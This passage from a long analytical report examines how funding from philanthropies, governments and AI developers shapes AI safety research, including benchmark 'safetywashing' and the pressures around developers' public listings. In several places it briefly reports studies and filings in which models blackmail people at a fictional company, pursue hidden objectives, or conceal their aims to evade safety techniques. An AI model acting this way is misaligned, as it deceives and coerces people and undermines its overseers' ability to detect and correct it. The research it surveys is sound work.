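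Smith asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy. Berger said that Redwood "clearly would not". He was praising his own grantee, but Coefficient supported it well before the incident made its work look necessary. An earlier grant recorded by Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. By September 2026 Coefficient had announced another grant of more than $70 million over two years, about five times as much per year.

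OpenAI could therefore draw on expertise that somebody else had paid to develop, but it still chose which experts to call on. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a company shifted a field by choosing which researchers to pay. A developer could have a similar effect by choosing which researchers get access, even if it never paid them.

### Governments, and companies that pay in kind

The best-known government funder is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and supports outside research. The institute began as a task force, which the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Its Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million, with backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Manifund could find no amounts for individual backers, so outsiders can't tell how much of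 the fund comes from companies.

In the United States, two of the agencies that paid for early AI research, DARPA and the NSF, now run a programme called AI Forge with a government centre for AI standards. It pays universities to study interpretability and ways of controlling AI systems, and its current awards are worth about $1.5 million for one year. Berger told Smith that government institutes in several countries have struggled to keep staff. He hopes regulators will later hire people who learned the work at organisations like Redwood.

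Some companies give computing instead of cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Researchers must use the credits to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Such gifts cost the giver less than their list price and can quietly steer research. Credits for training models pay for experiments that train models, but not for a sociologist to interview people who use them.

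### China

Evidence about China covers research papers much better than funding. In a July 2026 report, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April, up from about 36 in June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the lab as state-backed and notes that it has published its own evaluations of frontier risks.

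Independent researchers seem to have far less support. The writer Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes, says they have "basically no money". Chinese philanthropy gave about 14.6 billion yuan to science in 2023, but the national figures do not separate out AI safety. Foreign foundations cannot easily fill the gap, because the law requires them to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner's bank account. The state, universities and companies therefore probably funded the growth in papers, although no published figure shows how much each contributes.

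### When the money depends on AI companies

Much of the Western money has a different weakness. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budgets of the people who examine AI companies rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also invested. Four of the funders in the table therefore have ties to Anthropic's earliest backers, though some of those backers may have sold or given away their shares since. Developers' staff are another source of funding. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that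 the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. No reliable figure exists for how much staff already give to safety research. Berger described Anthropic's donors as a bunch of individuals and said he had "basically no idea" how much they would bring to Coefficient.

The company has also pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. The pledge needs stockholder approval, and Anthropic did not say when the vote would be, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026). In October, Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* put the pledge at $48 billion. A month later, 5% of the company was worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KQED gives. Anthropic has not promised any of the fund to safety research.

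Berger based the projection for this new wealth on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, Berger told Smith, they would give about $40 billion, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the very rich usually give much less, about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4.4 billion a year. Either sum would have to cover every cause the donors care about, but a tenth of the smaller one would still be more than Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

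The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote his questions for a strategy meeting in October and published them on 26 November with comments from about five well-informed people. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to such a fall, so the older donors might not be able to replace money lost from the newer ones.

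A foundation with $10 billion that gives away 10% of its assets each year would grant $1 billion. If 70% of its assets were in AI shares and those shares lost 80% of their value, it would have $4.4 billion left, and its yearly grants would drop to $440 million. With only 20% in AI shares, it could still give $840 million.

One of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would be so bad, since it might mean that AI progress had slowed and safety money mattered less. The argument has some merit, because a donor whose wealth grows with AI has the most to give when AI is advancing fastest, which is arguably when research on its dangers is most urgent. But share prices can also fall for reasons that leave the models just as dangerous. Competition could destroy the developers' profits, or, as Chen suggests, a government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Grants would then shrink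 while the need for them stayed the same. American machine translation research shrank after its few funders lost interest together in 1966.

Funders might also go easy on companies they profit from. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleges that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic's stock, and concludes that evaluators who depend on such money cannot be independent. The figure is unverified, and a shared financial interest doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, so the conclusion goes too far. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which are unlikely to raise AI companies' share prices. Coefficient announced in October that by default it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and will donate the shares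 to the Against Malaria Foundation. That removes one motive for leniency, but Coefficient's future budget may still depend on donors who hold AI shares.

People move between funders and developers too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, Coefficient's forerunner, at the end of October 2025 after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). ARPA's programme managers also came from the laboratories they funded, but the research was not about those laboratories. A grantmaker who might work for a developer may hesitate to fund its harshest critics, or may know better than others which questions matter there.

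### Compared with the earlier funders

The table sets three earlier funders beside three present ones. Practice has varied within each row, so the entries describe the usual arrangement.

| Funder | Who picks topics | Who owns the equipment | Who controls publication | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's computing office, 1960s | Mostly the laboratories | Mostly the laboratories | Researchers | ARPA, Congress |
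| AEC, reactor safety | The division developing reactors | The AEC and manufacturers | The AEC | The AEC, Congress |
| Bell Laboratories, transistor | The company | The company | The company, if the services did not object | The company |
| Frontier developer, own staff | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Coefficient Giving | Coefficient in its calls, grantees under general support | Developers, for closed frontier models | Grantees, within any terms of access | Coefficient, its donors |
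| UK Alignment Project | The institute and applicants | Developers, for closed frontier models | Researchers, within any terms of access | The government, other backers |

An AI developer's internal safety research looks most like Bell's research, because one company makes every decision. Its subject is closer to that of the AEC's research, but the AEC answered to a congressional committee and eventually had to let critics question its scientists in public.

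The philanthropies have no close match among the earlier funders. ARPA could pay for the computers its researchers needed, but Coefficient can't buy its grantees a closed frontier model. A researcher outside the companies may therefore need the goodwill of both a funder and the company that controls the model, and either can stop the work. Funders do sometimes withdraw. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly cancelled the rest of a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

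### Does access require the developers' money?

The best argument for developer-funded research is that much of it needs access only a developer has. An outsider can question a closed model through a public service and record its answers. But she needs the model itself to explain those answers from its internal workings, and copies saved during training to find out when a behaviour appeared. She can't study a model before its release unless the company lets her. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that universities find it increasingly difficult to examine, reproduce or contest such systems. Developers' staff have this access every day, and they can get a fix into the next model without persuading another organisation to adopt it.

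But this is an argument for access, which a developer could give while someone else pays for the research. The OncoMouse is an encouraging precedent, because work on new subjects grew once DuPont eased its terms, even though DuPont was not paying for that work. Redwood's analysis for OpenAI shows that a developer will sometimes give access to an organisation funded mainly by others, at least after something has gone wrong.

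Separating the two would remove only part of a developer's influence. DuPont's original terms included review of articles, and a developer could demand the same or end access when it disliked the results. Some of the developers' reluctance would also be reasonable, because outsiders who can examine a model's parameters might leak them, and supervising visitors takes time from the people who understand the model best.

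How much this matters depends on how much research needs the newest models. Outsiders can already study the internal workings of open-weight models and retrain them without anyone's permission. That is enough for studying problems that also appear in weaker models, but not abilities that only the strongest models have.

The cost of computing makes a clean separation even harder. Anthropic's $4.1 billion for research and training in 2025 was more than twice what all the philanthropies on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. Outsiders with full access could examine a frontier model, but they could not afford to train several versions of it to find out what caused a fault. They would need the developer to run the experiment or lend them its computers, and either way the developer would be paying for the research.

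## What does the history predict for AI developers' safety research, and do their papers fit?

A frontier developer controls its internal safety research from start to finish. If the earlier funders are a guide, that research should reflect the company's needs. Almost any set of papers would fit that claim, but the history also supports five predictions specific enough that the papers could contradict them.

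### Five predictions

Judging by this history, AI developers will probably put the most effort into safety research that also makes a product more useful or helps them release it. Fairchild learned to protect its transistors with oxide because a missile contractor demanded reliability. In medicine, Fabbri and colleagues found that companies favoured research topics that could lead to products.

The history predicts that AI developers will do little research that might show a system should not be built or sold. Drug companies cancelled Robert Winkle's contracts after he began to test their drugs more rigorously, and the AEC let its tests of emergency cooling fall years behind schedule while utilities built reactors. The AEC did eventually run those tests, so we should still expect some research of this kind from developers.

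The history suggests that a company will publish most freely where secrecy would bring it no advantage. Bell taught other firms about transistors partly because its parent company would benefit from better ones, whoever improved them.

Research will probably follow the measures its funder chooses. DARPA's speech researchers worked to lower the word error rate, and drug companies' money helped make irregular heartbeats the standard measure in cardiology.

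The research agenda will probably change when the funder's circumstances change. American research on machine translation shrank when its few government funders lost interest, and ARPA moved towards applied work after Congress demanded that its research be relevant to the military.

Papers are poor evidence about secrecy and changed circumstances, which are easier to see in publication limits, dismissals and abandoned commitments. They are better evidence about usefulness, unwelcome findings and measures, but anyone who writes predictions in 2026 for papers written years earlier already has a fair idea of what the papers contain. There is also a forecast that was made in advance, which provides a harder test.

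### What three developers published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the technical safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, and if it could help people build AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best. The last column of the table summarises what they thought the work would do for a company's products.

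| Approach | Papers | Share | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Allows use in riskier settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Some lessons for improving models |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | 4% | May make models less valuable |
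| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Makes models much more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Little |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Interactions among several AI systems | 0 | 0% | Valuable as AI agents spread |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Little, except to permit release |

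The largest category grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Researchers first developed it for safety, but training with it also made models respond sensibly to requests instead of just continuing the text. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour versions that would be useful soon over speculative ones, such as having two models argue in front of a human judge.

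Besides usefulness, Delaney and colleagues considered two other incentives, reputation and regulation. Reputation matters because a chatbot that threatens its users, as Microsoft's did in 2023, embarrasses its maker. Regulation can encourage interpretability research, because a company that understands its models will find it easier to obey a rule that requires explanations. It can also discourage that research, because the company may fear that progress will bring such rules sooner. Delaney and colleagues left out the values of staff and managers because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of topics, and because they thought companies might become more driven by profit.

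Human feedback, robustness and safety evaluations account for 50 of the 80 papers. All three help a company sell a model or justify releasing it, so they fit the prediction about usefulness fairly well. Interpretability fits less well, because its commercial benefit is uncertain. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that the company's history and values explained them better than any incentive that all companies share.

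Honesty research fits the prediction worst. A model that stops inventing facts is plainly a better product, yet the three companies published only three papers on honesty. It seems fairer to record this as a failed prediction, even though the companies may have kept their most valuable honesty work unpublished. If unpublished research can always explain a low count, no count could refute the prediction.

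### A forecast of neglect

Delaney and colleagues then forecast which subjects would stay neglected unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for them. They named safety by design, interactions among AI systems, and "model organisms", fairly simple AI systems that researchers give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it.

They had good reasons to expect companies to avoid model organisms. News of a deceptive model could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that had demonstrated a danger might be easier to sue when something went wrong. But they added that Anthropic, which had pioneered this research, might continue it anyway.

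The forecast was wrong about model organisms. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, so that other teams could practise finding it. In June OpenAI researchers reported that training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow subject could make it misbehave much more widely. That same month Anthropic published tests in which leading models, including its own, sometimes blackmailed people at a fictional company. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues ran scenarios of this kind on 21 models and found that models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse.

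Two developers published research that makes their products look dangerous, even though doing so still risked alarm, regulation and lawsuits. This counts against the theory that funders avoid such research. But a handful of papers doesn't show what share of their effort developers now give to it.

The evidence on interactions among AI systems is too patchy to score the prediction. The count of zero was partly due to the search method, which missed work Google DeepMind had published on cooperation between agents. In December 2025 its researchers also published *Distributional AGI Safety*, on controlling large groups of agents that trade and work together. The subject was fairly well known outside the companies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts game-theoretic models of AI ecosystems 66 times in its sample of the safety literature, as often as circuit analysis,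 a well-known branch of interpretability.

The forecast about safety by design seems to have held, but that is weak evidence about funders' influence. Agent foundations, one part of that category, is the attempt to define ideas such as "agency" and "optimisation" mathematically. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), it fell from 17.6% of all safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the earlier figure may rest on only a few dozen papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with no product to protect, had long promoted this research but also moved away from it because it doubted that results would come in time.

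Developers have also let outsiders check some of their claims about dangerous behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025 and 2026, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar review at Google DeepMind. Such reports could show that a model is unfit for release, but they also help a developer argue that it is fit. Because they can do both, they don't fit neatly into a theory that predicts much research on permitting release and little on preventing it.

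### The dangers of everyday use

Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on developing safe models. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, asked whether companies also study what happens when people use the models. They compared five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025.

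They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). To find the safety research, they selected papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "bias" or "robustness", then had an OpenAI model check each one and assign it to one of eight subjects. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. In most comparisons, they divided credit among authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

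The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety papers, for words related to high-stakes uses and harms. They found matches in 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output). They concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks.

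The gap is small. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 of these papers in just over five years, 26 more than they did. Safety in general made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The differences between subjects are more informative than the total. The last column of the table shows how many papers the companies would have published on each subject if it had made up the same share of their output as of the universities'.

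| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers expected at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

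Companies wrote twice as many papers on errors as they would have at the universities' rate, and errors are the fault that most obviously makes a model worse to use. Without those papers, the figures are roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. This breakdown supports the prediction about usefulness better than the headline figures do.

The evidence that companies avoid unwelcome subjects is weaker. They wrote about as much as expected on persuasion, flattery and addiction, although a product designed to keep people talking could directly cause these harms. They wrote much less on medicine, but several of the universities have medical schools, and a keyword search also picks up papers on using AI in hospitals that are unrelated to safety. Only about a quarter of the medical papers were safety research. The gap in misinformation research is the most suspicious because it has no similar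 explanation.

The gap is too small for company money to be the main reason so few researchers study these subjects. It could still have some influence, though, because the companies have much better data. A developer has records of how people actually use its models, while a university researcher has to rely on leaked or donated conversations and incident reports. If both groups were equally interested, we would expect the companies to have published more.

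The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the study. None of them is a frontier developer, but they could also have influenced the research. The study came from the AI Disclosures Project and recommends that companies disclose more data. Such a group has a reason to look for gaps that disclosure would fill. But it published its counts, so readers can see that they support a milder conclusion than "severely neglect".

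Research on social media offers a closer parallel to the misinformation gap. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49% of the published research it examined. The ties were unusually common in papers on why users share misinformation and rare in papers on how the platforms work. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred research that blames users, although the paper acknowledges that it can't prove the money changed what researchers studied.

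### Do researchers follow the developers' measures?

To show that a new model is safer, developers usually report benchmark scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these scores measure anything apart from general ability.

They used the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's "capabilities score". They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order, and a figure near zero no relationship. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means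 a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervising very capable models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
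| Human Jailbreaks | Resists users' tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just agree with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general ability. For example, a developer can raise its score on TruthfulQA just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing". They blame some of it on companies' public relations and some on researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, a temptation that philanthropists create.

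This shows that the measures can mislead, but it doesn't show that developers chose them for that reason. Universities and non-profits designed many of them. The best example of a developer's choice of measure involves BBQ, a test of social bias. Its designers wrote ambiguous questions to reveal prejudice and, for contrast, versions with enough information to answer correctly. Scores on the contrast questions have a 77% correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind still presented these scores as a safety result.

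Developers' influence on measures is clearer in their safety frameworks, which set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most developers monitor two to four kinds of danger, mainly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, and that few explain what they leave out. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. They could therefore omit a danger because nobody knows how to measure it, even if it is the one that most needs research.

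The wider field has a similar preference for what is easy to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for known dangers defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less serious harms.

Pass rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. One Anthropic model refused similar shares of requests involving self-harm (97.8%) and hate speech (95.1%), but about 5 in 10,000 real queries concerned self-harm, against 14 in 10,000 for hate speech. Multiplying each failure rate by these frequencies gives about one bad answer in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate speech.

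Later studies suggest that the choice of benchmark matters even more than Ren and colleagues' results imply. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from up to 192 models to eight benchmarks and found that no single "safety" score could summarise the results. Three traits explained 77% of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were practically unrelated. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Customers dislike pointless refusals, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce them. In this case, the funder's interest may discourage researchers from pursuing one score too far.

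Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. One small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, came first of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour. On the benchmark that asks models to recognise unsafe behaviour, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score. Scores on that benchmark were closely related to general knowledge under the official scoring rule and hardly at all under another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, also reports that different benchmarks produce contradictory rankings.

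A developer can therefore affect which model looks safest by choosing the test. It is harder to show that researchers then work on whatever the test rewards. In speech recognition, DARPA set the tests, and the participants quickly adopted the methods that won. No single funder has had that much control over safety benchmarks, and nobody has shown a comparable change of methods after a developer adopted a safety benchmark.

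### Tractability, values and fashion

Researchers might have chosen the same subjects no matter who paid them. They like problems they can make progress on, and training models with human feedback quickly produced visible improvements. Interpretability yields publishable results and doesn't require the largest models, so it also suits researchers without much money.

Difficulty may also explain why universities neglect the effects of AI on its users. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. Respondents agreed that research on people was valuable, but said they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers valued such work less than others and collaborated less with other disciplines. These obstacles would exist without any company money, but they are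 less of an excuse for a developer with millions of users.

Researchers' values explain some things that profit does not. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms partly on a concern with existential risk, the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. A researcher with this concern would study a model's hidden aims before its release, whether a company, a philanthropist or a government paid her. She would also want to build model organisms, which developers do build, though their commercial incentives gave reason to expect otherwise. But her concern doesn't explain why developers wrote twice the expected number of papers on factual errors, which commercial incentives explain easily. Both motives seem to influence developers' research, and hiring combines them, because a company can choose researchers whose concerns suit its interests.

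Fashion also matters. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while papers on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. These figures cover the whole field, not just the developers. The change came as chatbots spread, so researchers may simply have turned to the systems everyone was using. But companies built those systems, and Chesterman and Loy point out that AI research has moved towards private laboratories that have the data, computing and engineers. Universities may therefore have followed the developers' interests without taking their money.

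Citations are one way that could happen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 to identify their funders. Among papers from 2018 onwards, the median company-funded one had 86 citations, against 44 for those with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with none. A student looking for a topic is more likely to come across the company-funded work.

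The study's other results are less worrying than its title, which also mentions "greater insularity" and "larger recency bias". Company-funded papers cited one another about 2% more than average, but papers in the other two groups cited their own group by an even larger margin. The references in company-funded papers were only about three months newer than those in unfunded papers. The correlation between type of funding and citations was 0.133, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and colleagues state. Companies also publish widely used tools, which other researchers have to cite. The papers studied were about AI in general, not safety, and mostly appeared before the chatbot boom.

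Fashions can also start outside the companies. By mid-2024 the three developers had published nothing that Delaney and colleagues classed as control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Philanthropically funded researchers at Redwood had recently set out the idea, and Delaney and colleagues expected developers to take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a plan for its safety research whose second line of defence was to monitor models and restrict their access in case training had failed to align them.

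## Does the need for capital change what safety staff may study and publish?

Two of the five predictions are that a developer will be most open where secrecy brings it no advantage, and that its research agenda will change when its circumstances do. Both are easier to test on events than on papers. The biggest change in developers' circumstances since 2023 is the amount of money they need.

### What the developers have promised to pay

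Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus describing its finances and risks. Anthropic filed one in October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended version lists about $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

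According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion. Together, the remaining cash and the offering would cover less than a quarter of the commitments, so the rest has to come from customers or more investors. Spread evenly over 20 years, the payments would be about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it can pay as long as its sales hold up.

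Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching staff donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit. OpenAI is losing much more. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Even Google, with its large advertising profits, announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

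A developer that holds back a model for more tests still has to pay for its computers, and may lose customers to rivals in the meantime. A safety researcher whose results could delay a release therefore has to persuade colleagues who have a strong financial argument against waiting, even if no investor interferes.

Anthropic's public shareholders could hardly interfere with safety research by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can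 overrule the trust, which he considers "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Investors can also pressure a company by selling its shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, a commentary from June, suggested that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if a rival released a stronger model first. A low share price would make raising money more expensive and hurt employees who own shares. The shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December, so it is too early to tell whether this has happened.

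### How Anthropic describes the danger to investors

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that risks of all kinds take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Some of the warnings are about safety research. Anthropic says its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

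Nolan thinks these may be the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before a listing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound like a normal company. The two writers are probably using different standards. The warnings are extraordinary for a company, but much milder than statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

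Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is written for investors, who can sue a company that hid a serious risk, so a long list of risks protects the company. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is unusually open, and their mild wording doesn't show much about whether the need for capital has made it less open.

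Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that its decisions about safety involve commercial goals and competitive pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). In the November version, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. If he is right, commercial pressure favours research on automating AI research, and safety staff will have to study systems that do more and more of their own work.

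### A promise of computing power

OpenAI made the most specific promise about research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, to be used over four years. As worded, this was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more computers.

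In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it never received the share of computing power it had been promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

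OpenAI had named the topic and the amount of computing power in advance, and people who were supposed to get it said that they didn't. This is good evidence that a developer's priorities affected safety research, but it doesn't show that the need for capital was the reason. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever's support, and then reinstated him, so relations between the team's leaders and the company were already bad. Leike also continued to work on the same problems after moving to Anthropic, much as physicists took their questions about mass to CERN after Congress cancelled the Super Collider.

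### Safety staff who report to research

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the reorganisation in a memo to staff. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

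The AEC's safety experiments suffered from a similar dependence on the division that developed reactors. But a safety team close to the people who train the models can also learn about problems earlier and get them fixed. Saachi Jain, who became interim head of safety systems in the reorganisation, explained two months later why OpenAI would not release its next model. The merger was a business decision, and there is no evidence so far that it changed what the safety teams study.

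### Anthropic's promise to pause

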